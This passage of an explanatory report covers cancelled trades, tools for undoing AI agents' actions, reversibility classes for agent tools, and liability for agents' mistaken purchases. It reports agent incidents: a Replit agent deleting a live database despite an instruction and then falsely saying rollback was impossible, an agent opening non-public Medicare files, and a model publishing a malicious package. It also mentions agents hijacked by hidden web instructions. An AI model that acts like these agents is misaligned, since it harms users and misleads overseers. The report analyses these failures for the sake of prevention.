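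Trading in nickel on the LME fell steeply after the market reopened, but had recovered much of the loss by 2024. Many traders said they had lost confidence in the exchange, which could explain the fall, but other changes at the time may also have reduced trading. The LME introduced daily price limits, and on several of the first days the price hit the limit and trading almost stopped. It also kept the nickel market closed during Asian hours until March 2023. Prices remained erratic, which made positions riskier and margin more expensive. Indonesia was producing more nickel in forms that sellers can't deliver under the LME contract, which made the contract less useful for some hedgers.

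A simple comparison of volumes before and after March 2022 would attribute all of this to the cancellations. Comparing nickel with copper and aluminum on the same exchange is better, because it removes whatever affected metals trading in general. But this comparison would understate the damage if traders lost faith in the LME as a whole and traded less copper too, and overstate it if they avoided nickel because its price was so unstable.

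Volume also isn't a good measure of trust. A stainless steel maker whose supply contracts refer to the LME price may have to hedge there even if it distrusts the exchange, while a fund that trades nickel only for profit can leave. If hedgers come back and funds do not, volume may recover while the number of firms willing to buy during a panic stays lower. A more informative measure would be how much nickel traders can sell at short notice without moving the price, particularly on volatile days.

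### What a power to cancel should say

The written rules largely decided both cases. The Singapore judges were enforcing a contract between companies, so Quoine needed a right to cancel, which it had given up by agreement. The London judges, by contrast, gave the LME considerable latitude because it was responsible for keeping the market orderly. A private platform that copied the LME's wording could not count on the same latitude.

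Both operators also had an interest in the outcome. Quoine had lent to the two buyers, who did not have enough bitcoin to pay, so it faced a loss if the trades stood. The LME's clearing house risked heavy losses if members defaulted. Neither operator necessarily acted in bad faith, but traders on the losing side had reason to wonder, and they have no way to check when an operator has broad discretion.

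A narrower power to cancel trades would have answered some of their doubts. Suppose an exchange's terms required it to cancel, within two hours, any trade priced at more than twice or less than half the previous day's average across several exchanges. Under those terms, Quoine would have had to cancel B2C2's sale at 250 times the market rate, provided it noticed in time. Quoine did not notice until the next day, so a platform with nobody on duty at midnight would need a longer time limit.

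Assuming an average of $48,000, the same rule would have covered only nickel trades above about $96,000. The LME would have had to leave most of the morning's trades in place and find another way to deal with the margin calls, such as stopping trading hours earlier.

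## Undoing the work of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Much of what AI agents do involves no contract that a court could set aside. They edit files, change databases and send messages, and users usually need software to undo these actions. Database programmers worked on the same problem decades ago, and the newer tools for agents build on their solutions.

### Transactions and sagas

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. To move $100 between two accounts, a bank's database has to lower one balance and raise the other. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the database discards the unfinished transaction, so the $100 doesn't vanish. If both steps succeed, the database commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent.

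Databases often lock the records involved in a transaction until it commits, so that other programs can't use half-finished results. Holding a lock for a tenth of a second is harmless, but holding it for several hours is not. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a chain of short ones, called a saga. Each step commits separately, so other programs can use the records between steps. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating step that undoes its effect. If a step fails, the database runs the compensating steps for those that have already committed.

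An agent that arranges a business trip could work in the same way. It books a $400 flight, reserves a hotel and emails a client that its user will arrive on Tuesday. The compensating steps are to cancel the flight and hotel and send a correction. If the hotel is full, the agent cancels the flight, but the airline may keep a $75 fee. If the email has already gone out, the client may have moved another meeting to make room, which a correction would not reverse.

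Sending the email last would avoid this problem, because a full hotel would then cost only the $75. But if the client has to agree to Tuesday before the agent can book anything, the email has to go first. The compensating steps can also fail, for example if the airline fare can't be cancelled.

A more serious problem is that a saga starts compensating only when a step fails, and many of an agent's mistakes look like successes. If the agent books the whole trip for the wrong week, the airline confirms the flight, the hotel confirms the room and the email arrives, so the software detects no error. The user may notice a month later, when cancelling costs more.

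By then, other people may have acted on the bookings. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a database paper from 1990, proposed leaving such later work intact. The result may differ from what would have happened without the mistake. For example, if the agent took the last seat and another traveller chose a different airline because the flight was full, cancelling the agent's booking leaves that traveller booked with the other airline.

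### Acting first and checking afterwards

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to agents built on language models. GoEX is a runtime, a program that carries out the actions an agent proposes. The paper argues that people find it easier to judge a result than to check code or commands before they run. It therefore proposes letting the agent act, showing the user what happened, and letting the user keep or undo the result.

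GoEX can undo an action more easily when it has more control over the system it is acting on. It can save earlier versions of a file or database that it fully controls. It has less access to an email account, so it might copy a message before deleting it. Saving a version after every action uses a lot of storage, so the designers suggest grouping actions and saving between groups. A user could also ask for the all-or-nothing rule of a database transaction, so that one failed step returns everything to the start.

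Some actions can't be undone. An email, for example, can't be recalled once too much time has passed. For such actions, Patil and colleagues recommend "damage confinement", which means limiting beforehand what the agent can do. A user could let it read emails but not send them. She might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still deny the agent access to her bank.

Checking an agent's work afterwards works well for a chart or a web page, where mistakes are usually visible. It works less well for a spreadsheet from which the agent has removed three of 2,000 rows. It comes too late for anything that has already reached another person, so users need to know in advance which actions they can undo.

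### Rewinding an agent's files and context

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent go back to an earlier point in its work. Each time the language model makes a decision, the system saves the agent's working folder and its context (the instructions, earlier actions and results that the model works from). An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier save point and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

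In one test task, an agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and catalogue some images without changing six deliberately damaged files. Because of a wrong setting, the cataloguing program overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that could only carry on made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started again from scratch got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task.

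Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 62.2% when they could only carry on. The team also continued each of 50 stuck runs both ways. Rewinding rescued 15, and carrying on rescued 4.

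The team built these tasks itself from existing benchmarks, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a project's history. Such operations are common in real engineering, but they favor a system that can rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, the score rose much less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

When the system restored the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all, presumably because the context no longer matched the files.

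In the tests, the agent also found out when it had failed, but a client who receives a wrong email may not tell it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in which a reviewer, also a language model, periodically inspects the agent's work even if the agent has not asked for help. If the work has gone wrong, the system looks for the latest save point that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible. The system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. But a reviewer that sees only the agent's own record may miss a mistake that looks like a success.

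### Effects that a rewind does not reach

AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. It can't undo network requests or anything that an outside service has done in response. If an agent sends an email, gets stuck and rewinds to a point before the email, its restored context doesn't show that the email went out, so the agent may send it again unless the note mentions it.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products have an undo button, and Ding and colleagues call it a map of the field, not a complete count.

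The 27 works also mix three kinds of rollback. Suppose an agent has stored a fraudster's bank details as a regular supplier's, has paid five invoices to that account, and is halfway through a sixth.

- Internal-state rollback corrects the bank details in the agent's memory.
- Workflow rollback stops the sixth payment and compensates for the steps already taken towards it.
- External-effect rollback gets back the money from the first five.

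Correcting the memory takes seconds but recovers none of the money. Ding and colleagues think the figure of 27 almost certainly overstates how much work exists on external effects, the hardest kind to undo. They also point out that an agent has to prepare for a rollback when it acts. If it did not record which stored details it used for each payment, someone who discovers the fraud has to search every payment to find the five that went wrong.

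### Getting other people to reverse an action

Undoing an external effect usually requires someone else's cooperation. Chan and colleagues propose rollback tools that would include a way for users to request a reversal and a mechanism for carrying it out. The tools would let users undo the actions of a malfunctioning or hijacked agent, and could also protect people who had never used that agent. For example, some malicious messages hijack an agent and make it forward them to other agents. The channel's operator could withdraw such a message before it spreads further.

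A right of reversal could also encourage trade between agents. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two users let their agents trade on the condition that the trade is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. Quoine's terms had no such condition when it tried to cancel B2C2's trades. The monitor would still need to see enough of the exchange between the agents to tell trickery from hard bargaining.

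The people who would have to reverse agents' actions may resist, because reversals make a merchant's demand harder to predict and take staff or computing time to check each request. A company can install rollback for its own files without asking anyone, but a hotel gains little by letting strangers' agents cancel late. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene if the benefits are large enough, as Congress did for credit cards.

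To limit moral hazard, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms such as a deductible (a fixed first part of each loss that the user bears) or a co-payment (a percentage of it). These would have to be large to change behavior much. Suppose a user can spend an hour, which she values at $30, checking her agent's work, and this lowers the chance of a $1,000 mistake from 10% to 5%. Checking saves $50 on average, so it is worth doing. If a rollback service covers the whole loss, she gains nothing by checking. With a $100 deductible she gains $5, and with a 20% co-payment she gains $10, both less than the $30 her hour is worth. She would have to bear at least 60% of the loss for checking to be worth her time, and few people would buy a service that covered so little.

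A flat premium doesn't encourage her to be careful either, because she pays the same amount whether or not she checks. A premium based on the agent's record would work better. Chan and colleagues ask whether access to rollback could depend on an agent's reliability, which would reward developers for preventing mistakes that users can't easily catch.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, November 2026) sorts the actions an agent can take by how far anyone can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The tools came from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a set of related tools.

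| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
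| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without authorization | 115 |

Most of the tools only read or search. Of the 203 that do more, 115 (57%) are in the highest class. This figure counts tools, not how often agents use them, so the irreversible share of what agents do to the world could differ. For example, an agent might edit files a thousand times for every message it sends.

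An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Nobody outside their control can have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private draft can meet all three conditions if the software saved the old version. An edit to a public web page fails the third condition as soon as a stranger reads it, even if the owner has a complete backup.

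By these definitions, the flight in the earlier example would probably be R2 if the airline charges a fixed cancellation fee. The email to the client would be R4. The whole trip is only as reversible as its least reversible step, and an action with several effects likewise takes the highest class among them.

The software that applies the classes treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4. It can also use the details of a request to give a lower class to a narrowly defined, harmless use of a powerful tool. A company can lower a class if it records its reasons, such as that it saves a copy before every edit, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

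MCP lets toolmakers attach hints, such as whether a tool only reads or might destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. When the hints are translated into the five classes, no tool falls into R2, because the hints cannot show that an action is refundable. Using the hints instead of the labels would change whether approval is required for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would run without the approval that the labels require, and 41 would need approval that the labels do not require.

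A normally harmless action can also become dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. An agent that has read a private file might reveal its contents by opening a web address, since the address can carry information. Once the agent has read data, the software can therefore treat any action that might send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval only when the agent changed something. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But the rule did better against attacks only because it treated web pages as a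 possible leak, and nobody tested whether users would have refused. They may approve an action they should refuse, as three people did with Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders.

### Restoring a file can erase later work

A saved copy is enough to restore a file if nobody has edited it since the agent did. But suppose an agent changes one paragraph of a report at 10 a.m., a colleague edits the report at noon, and the user notices the agent's mistake at 2 p.m. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing such an edit.

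| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work lost | Nothing changed | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work lost | Nothing changed | Nothing changed |

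The first method always removes the mistake along with whatever the colleague added. Merging is the best of the three methods, but when both people have changed the same line, someone still has to decide what it should contain.

They found the same problem in SQLite, a widely used database program. An agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test comparing the two would have reported complete success. Checking for later changes before deleting the table saved the row but also left the agent's table in place.

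The result was worse with Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. The documented way to undo the agent's version was to go back one version. But a contributor had recorded another version in the meantime, so going back removed the contributor's version from the current history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk.

The colleague, like a trader left with half a hedge, loses by relying on something that someone else then undoes. In both cases, a narrow correction disturbs fewer people than a general cancellation. In another SQLite test, the agent changed one row and someone else later changed a different one. Restoring only the old value in the agent's row fixed the mistake and kept the other person's change.

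These tests used small, artificial files and made the later edits one at a time. They don't show what happens if a colleague types during the restoration, which is likely in a shared document.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the surrounding software, even for a single tool, so no single label for "close tab" is right in every case. The researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a simple box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in an editor with formatting.

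### How much the labels can bear

The 536 labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. For 139 of the 148, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the review is not an independent check, as the researchers acknowledge in the preprint.

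The 51% match rate probably understates how good the labels are overall, because the sample included every tool in the two rarest classes, R1 and R2. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 draft labels in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. If each class's match rate in the sample held for the whole class, the review would match about 74% of all 536 labels.

But the disagreement is concentrated in R1, the restorable class, where it matters most because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something first and tell the user afterwards. Sufi agreed with the label for only one of the 31 tools in that class. He rated 15 as only compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. If his ratings are closer to the truth, the agent should have asked first in the other 30 cases.

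The definitions cause part of the disagreement. The draft labels don't account for incidental notifications, such as the automatic email a colleague receives when someone edits a shared task. A reviewer who thinks that email means an outside party has seen the change will choose a higher class. Even careful people will keep giving the same tool different labels until the definitions are clear about such cases.

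The software applied its rules correctly in all 738 test cases. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are right. No one tested whether the classes reduce harm when people use agents at work. For now, the classes are more useful as a list of questions to ask before giving an agent a tool than as reliable answers.

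### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, offered a refund and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

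Reversibility Classes rates deleting a live database as R4 if nobody has saved a copy. It could be R1 if the user can restore a complete copy himself and no outsiders are affected. In this case a saved copy existed, so the records were recoverable, but Lemkin could not get back the hours he spent on the problem. The refund was compensation for the trouble.

The agent's false report could have made the damage permanent. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started re-entering the records by hand, and restoring the old copy later could have erased that work. A user is better off relying on a tested recovery procedure than on the agent's account of what it can undo.

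The class would also have been useful before the deletion. In the registry, the SQLite tool for changing data is R4 by default, because it commits each change immediately and a later rollback command cannot undo it. A program that enforced the default would have stopped and prompted for confirmation, whereas Lemkin's instruction to make no changes was only text that the agent could fail to follow.

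### Medicare files and a public software package

The classes are less helpful for a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people. A tool that only reads files is normally R0, the class in which an agent needs no further approval, but in this case the harm came from reading the files. Restoring a backup can't undo that harm, because opening a file doesn't alter its contents.

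This is because the classes describe only whether an action's effects can be undone, while other controls determine whether the agent should have access at all. Waghmare and Sufi state that their system does not replace authorization. Their rule about sending data out after reading it might have stopped the agent from passing the contents on, but not from seeing them.

Once the files had reached an outsider, Medicare could not undo the disclosure. OpenAI can limit how far the information spreads by deleting its copies, including any in the agent's logs, and keeping the contents out of the data it uses to train later models. Medicare has to take the company's word that no copy remains or pay someone to check.

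Anthropic disclosed the third incident in July 2026. Its model Mythos 5 had produced a malicious software package during a misconfigured cybersecurity test, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The package was on PyPI, a public collection of software from which programmers install other people's code.

It is easy to prevent new installations by removing a package from PyPI, but the copies already installed remain. Publishing something that strangers may run is therefore R4. Restoring those 15 systems fails the condition about authority, because Anthropic has no right to change other people's computers. The owners have to do the work, and first they have to learn that the package ran.

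An owner can restore a backup from before the installation, but this also removes everything she has saved since, as it did for the colleague who edited the report. Or she can remove the package and keep her later work, at the risk of missing something it changed. She should also replace any passwords the package could have read, because neither step protects a password that has already been stolen. Anthropic could compensate her for the time she lost to a mistake by an agent she had never used.

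## Disputed purchases by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Many AI agents will buy something their user did not want. Suppose Ruth tells her agent to buy running shoes for under $120, and it buys a $180 pair from an online shop that does not accept returns. No thief was involved, because Ruth authorized the agent to shop with her money, but she never agreed to this purchase.

An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, calls such purchases "misauthorized" to distinguish them from fraud and from purchases the user regrets. Each party has a plausible argument. Ruth set a limit. The shop received a valid order and sent the right shoes. The payment company received valid card details. The company that runs the agent may reply that Ruth's settings or purchase history allowed the choice. Each party may also have only part of the record.

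What Ruth can recover depends largely on how the agent paid.

### Credit cards leave room for argument

The $50 cap on liability for unauthorized credit card use helps Ruth only if the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to buy the shoes. An agent has apparent authority if the user's own conduct gives other people good reason to think it may act for her. Ruth's agent had no actual authority to spend $180, but because she had given it her card, it looked to the shop like any other customer's agent.

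A second Mondaq article, on payment law, concludes that apparent authority "arguably" covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The CFPB's comment on cardholders who lend their cards supports the same conclusion. Ruth could answer that apparent authority depends on what the shop could reasonably believe, and that a shop had less reason to assume there was no spending limit if it knew it was dealing with software and could easily have checked. A court might also treat the agent as Ruth's tool, as the UN model law does, and decide that she made the purchase herself, which would leave her with no claim of unauthorized use.

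Ruth can also refuse the parcel and report a billing error, arguing that she never accepted the shoes. The shop will reply that it sent exactly what her agent ordered, on terms that ruled out returns. According to the payment-law article, the billing-error rule gives consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase, and some are likely to present ordinary regret as a problem with acceptance or delivery. The article's claim that the issuer must credit the account after a reasonable investigation is too strong, because an issuer that finds no error within the deadline can leave the charge in place. If Ruth wins, the issuer will usually recover the $180 from the shop through a chargeback.

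Her right to withhold payment over a claim against the merchant is less useful. The shoes cost more than the $50 minimum, but the shop described them accurately and delivered them, so it is hard to see what her claim would be. Section 10 of the 1999 Act does not help either, because her own agent made the mistake.

### Debit cards and shared credentials

If the agent used Ruth's debit card, Regulation E generally treats the payment as authorized because she gave the agent the means to make it. According to the payment-law article, this holds even if the agent exceeds her instructions. The rule makes some sense because the bank sees only a valid card number and cannot know about her private $120 limit. Ruth can tell the bank that the agent may no longer use the card, but this protects her only from later purchases.

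Regulation E doesn't cover complaints about the goods either. She therefore loses the $180 unless the shop refunds it or the card network's rules let her bank try a chargeback.

Lawyers disagree about how clearly the law divides risk between customers and banks. The payment-law article calls the division "sufficiently clear," but National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that regulators have indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying. The first view is most convincing if the agent has Ruth's own card number or password. It is weaker if she approved a payment credential meant to work only up to $120 and the system let $180 through, because she never gave the agent the means to spend that much.

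It is also weaker if a criminal hijacks the agent with instructions hidden on a web page. Ruth gave her card to the agent, not the criminal, but the two payments would look the same to her bank. According to an October 2026 article on Mondaq, it may be hard to tell early in a dispute whether an agent misread its instructions, was taken over by a criminal, or was a criminal's agent posing as a legitimate one.

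### Bank transfers and stablecoins

The agent could instead log in to Ruth's bank and transfer $180 to the shop. Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from consumer accounts, so it again counts against her that she shared her password. Her bank can't start a chargeback because no card network is involved.

Wires and business payments come under Article 4A, which can be harsher on customers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A running club whose agent overspent from its business account would have little hope of recovering the money from the bank.

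A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. If Ruth gives the agent control of a wallet holding 500 of these tokens and it sends 180 to the shop, she has no card issuer to complain to. Once the blockchain has confirmed the payment, she generally has to ask the shop to return the tokens. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze tokens, but it would have no good reason to do so when the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Whether Regulation E covers such wallets is unsettled, and the regulation might not help Ruth even if it does, because she gave the agent control of her wallet.

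| Means of payment | Ruth's best argument | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | She never accepted the shoes, or the shop had no good reason to think the agent could spend $180 | Ruth or the shop |
| Debit card | The credential she shared did not extend to a $180 payment | Ruth |
| Bank transfer | The same, if the bank gave the agent its own limited access | Ruth |
| Stablecoin | The shop should refund her voluntarily | Ruth |

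Ruth could easily prevent the problem by putting only 120 tokens in the stablecoin wallet, but a prepaid card with $120 on it would work just as well.

With any of these methods, Ruth might have a claim against the company that runs the agent. According to the payment-law article, such claims are the main uncertainty, because the statutes do not cover them and the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Her claim is strong because she set a numerical limit. But the agent overspent by only $60, too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

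The same article describes a harder case, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never said that she needed enough time to make the connection, because a human travel agent would have known.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

Visa released a framework for payments by AI agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The article lists the main duties of a company that lets users buy through agents: register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of the transaction.

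Visa's developer documentation explains how this works. The company first joins a registry, which lets Visa check the digital signatures of the company's agents. When Ruth adds her card, Visa gives the company a token that stands in for the card number. Ruth then sets up a passkey, a login credential tied to her device, and uses it to consent to a purchase instruction. If the passkey setup fails, the company can't create an instruction for her unless Visa has approved an exception. Her bank may also want to confirm her identity through its own app or a phone call, and the company must keep a record of every such attempt.

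According to the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a Visa subsidiary, an agent that is ready to buy sends the instruction's identification number to get the payment credentials, then reports the completed transaction. In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants tell which agents are genuine.

If the company turns Ruth's $120 into a limit that the system enforces, the $180 payment should fail and she will have nothing to dispute. But if the agent misunderstands her and records the limit as $200, the payment goes through and the record counts against her. The rules also leave open who pays for an agent's mistake. If the company follows them, it will probably be protected from Visa's fines, according to the payment-law article, but Ruth can still sue it for breach of contract.

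Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance for agents' purchases. Its Agent Pay system launched with Citi and US Bank as early issuers and authenticates the agents that use it, according to AlgeriaTech. These systems are already in use outside tests. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had made purchases for cardholders at independent European merchants.

### American Express's promise to pay for agents' errors

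American Express has gone further by promising to cover some of the losses. It announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026, when purchases by agents were still fairly uncommon (Fortune, 2026). The company said the protection would come "in the future," and the service for registering agents was also still in development.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions for the protection, which applies to US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered, use the company's developer kit and send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase instruction. The purchase must have deviated from that instruction, and the customer must first try to return the goods if she can. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

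Ruth's purchase would fit these terms well. It is easy to verify that $180 is more than $120, and the condition about returns applies only "where possible," so the shop's no-returns policy should not defeat her claim. But if she had asked for the "best" running shoes, the company might refuse the claim, because it may exclude instructions that are subjective or that it can't verify. It would presumably also refuse if the agent had bought a $115 pair that she found ugly.

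The terms do not specify who keeps the shoes. If Ruth gets $180 back and can sell the unworn pair for $100, she ends up $100 better off than before the purchase. She can also choose which errors to report. If the agent spends $130 on a pair, she can claim only if she dislikes them. A user who adds many precise conditions to her instruction, such as an exact color and delivery date, gets more chances to change her mind at the company's expense. The terms exclude fraudulent claims, but a claim like this might be truthful.

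American Express is in a better position than most banks to make this offer. The company notes in its press release that it acts as the card issuer, the network and the merchant's bank, so it sees both sides of a transaction. It can also pay a customer without first winning a dispute with another bank. It has not said whether it will absorb these losses or recover them from merchants or the agents' developers. If it absorbs them, developers will have less reason to prevent errors, unless American Express removes careless developers from its register. American Express can change the terms of the offer at any time.

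### What a signed instruction can prove

All these arrangements depend on knowing what the user asked for. A digital signature is one way to preserve this. Ruth's phone stores a secret key and uses it to sign the text of her instruction. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her phone's key signed exactly that text. If someone later changes $120 to $200, the check fails.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol supports agents' purchases at checkout, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. AlgeriaTech reports that in March 2026 Google and Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, open-source software that links the consumer's identity, original instructions and the outcome of the transaction in a tamper-resistant record.

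The October article on Mondaq lists the records that agents' payment systems generate, including intent mandates, which set out what the user wants, and cart mandates, which list what the agent is about to buy. It makes sense for Ruth's phone to sign the intent mandate and for the shop to sign the cart mandate, so that the company running the agent can't alter either one afterwards. In Ruth's case the two records would show an instruction to spend under $120 and an order for $180, which is good evidence that the agent made a mistake.

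But a signature shows only that someone used Ruth's key to approve the text, which may not match what she meant. The agent may have written the text. If she said "under $120" and the agent wrote "about $120, flexible," she might have approved it without reading carefully, as the Citibank staff did with a far larger payment. The record also can't show whether someone else was using her unlocked phone, or whether the shoes in the box matched the description. And it doesn't cover anything she never mentioned, such as whether she would accept shoes she couldn't return.

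Someone also has to keep the records, and the October article points out that a party to a dispute must be able to authenticate them, link them to a particular transaction and produce them when asked. The company that runs the agent will often hold the most useful logs, but it may also have the most to lose from showing them.

Even a perfect record might not get Ruth her money back. If she paid by debit card, the record would prove that the agent exceeded her instructions, but Regulation E may still treat the payment as authorized. With a credit card, the record would help her more if the shop had seen it before accepting the payment. A shop that accepted $180 from an agent carrying a signed limit of $120 could hardly claim it thought the agent had permission.

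However, shoppers have a good reason to hide their spending limits from merchants. A shop that knows Ruth will pay up to $120 may raise the price of a $95 pair to $119. It would be better for the card network to compare the instruction with the order and tell the shop only whether they match. That would stop many bad purchases without revealing Ruth's limit.

### Banks, merchants and regulators

In October 2026 several large American financial companies tried to keep agents out of their customers' accounts or make customers responsible for what the agents did. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they block outside agents that log in as the customer, according to National Law Review. Wells Fargo allowed agents, but only at the customer's risk. Under its new terms, effective 24 November, every transaction an agent makes counts as authorized by the customer. Similar terms apply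 at Chase from January 2027.

If these terms apply to the account Ruth's agent used, they make it harder for her to argue that the agent had only limited permission. They can't remove her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because consumers can't waive those by contract, but the Act offers her little protection anyway.

The banks mainly argue that agents are a security risk. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer and can do anything she can. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warned that a criminal who hijacks an agent could empty an account, and said that agents should not yet have access to financial accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

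This is a serious risk, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's savings from a checking account that pays about 0.1% interest to an account that pays 3.3% or more. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 a year instead of $10. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. The banks still let customers share their balances with outside services. This creates less risk of theft, but it also doesn't let an agent move deposits.

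Merchants want to rely on orders that look valid. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that when a card payment is disputed as unauthorized, the merchant usually bears the loss unless it can show that the customer authorized it, and that nobody had yet established how to show this when an agent placed the order. Merchants without a reliable way to show authorization are likely to let their fraud filters block agents. Amazon, Delta and Yelp have blocked some agents. Large merchants can also make the agent's provider accept the risk by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power, according to the payment-law article.

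Others think the AI companies should pay. A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, took a similar position at a conference in India, saying that a customer who fails to set suitable limits might be responsible for the result, but that the regulated company behind an agent could have to pay if the agent breaks clear limits (Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*). This seems the fairest rule for Ruth's shoes, since she did everything anyone could expect of her and the provider could have enforced a simple price limit. It is less clearly right for the traveller with the one-hour connection. A provider that had to pay for every such misjudgment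 might ask its users to approve so many details that they would be better off shopping for themselves.

Consumers also need protection from agents that serve someone else's interests. National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?* reports that law professor Mark Bartholomew has proposed independent audits, an "off" switch and rules against self-dealing. If the agent's provider earned a commission on the $180 shoes, the agent might have bought them for that reason rather than by mistake.

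American officials have not yet decided who should pay. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to say who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorized transfer, citing "a lot of unanswered questions." In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued against exempting AI companies from liability, telling a House committee that they should be liable for what they build, but he did not propose a rule for payments. The CFPB is reconsidering its rule on access to customers' bank data, which could determine whether banks must deal with agents that customers authorize.

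### The missing dispute figures

It is hard to judge how often purchases like Ruth's happen. The dispute-management company Chargebacks911 has warned that the payments industry is introducing agents without adequate ways to resolve the resulting disputes, The Paypers reports. It argues, plausibly, that fraud systems trained on human behavior will misjudge agents. But the company sells a system for recording what agents were permitted to do, so it benefits if merchants are worried, and its warning included no dispute rate. American Express also gave no rate when it announced its protection, although it predicted that merchants would see fewer disputes and chargebacks.

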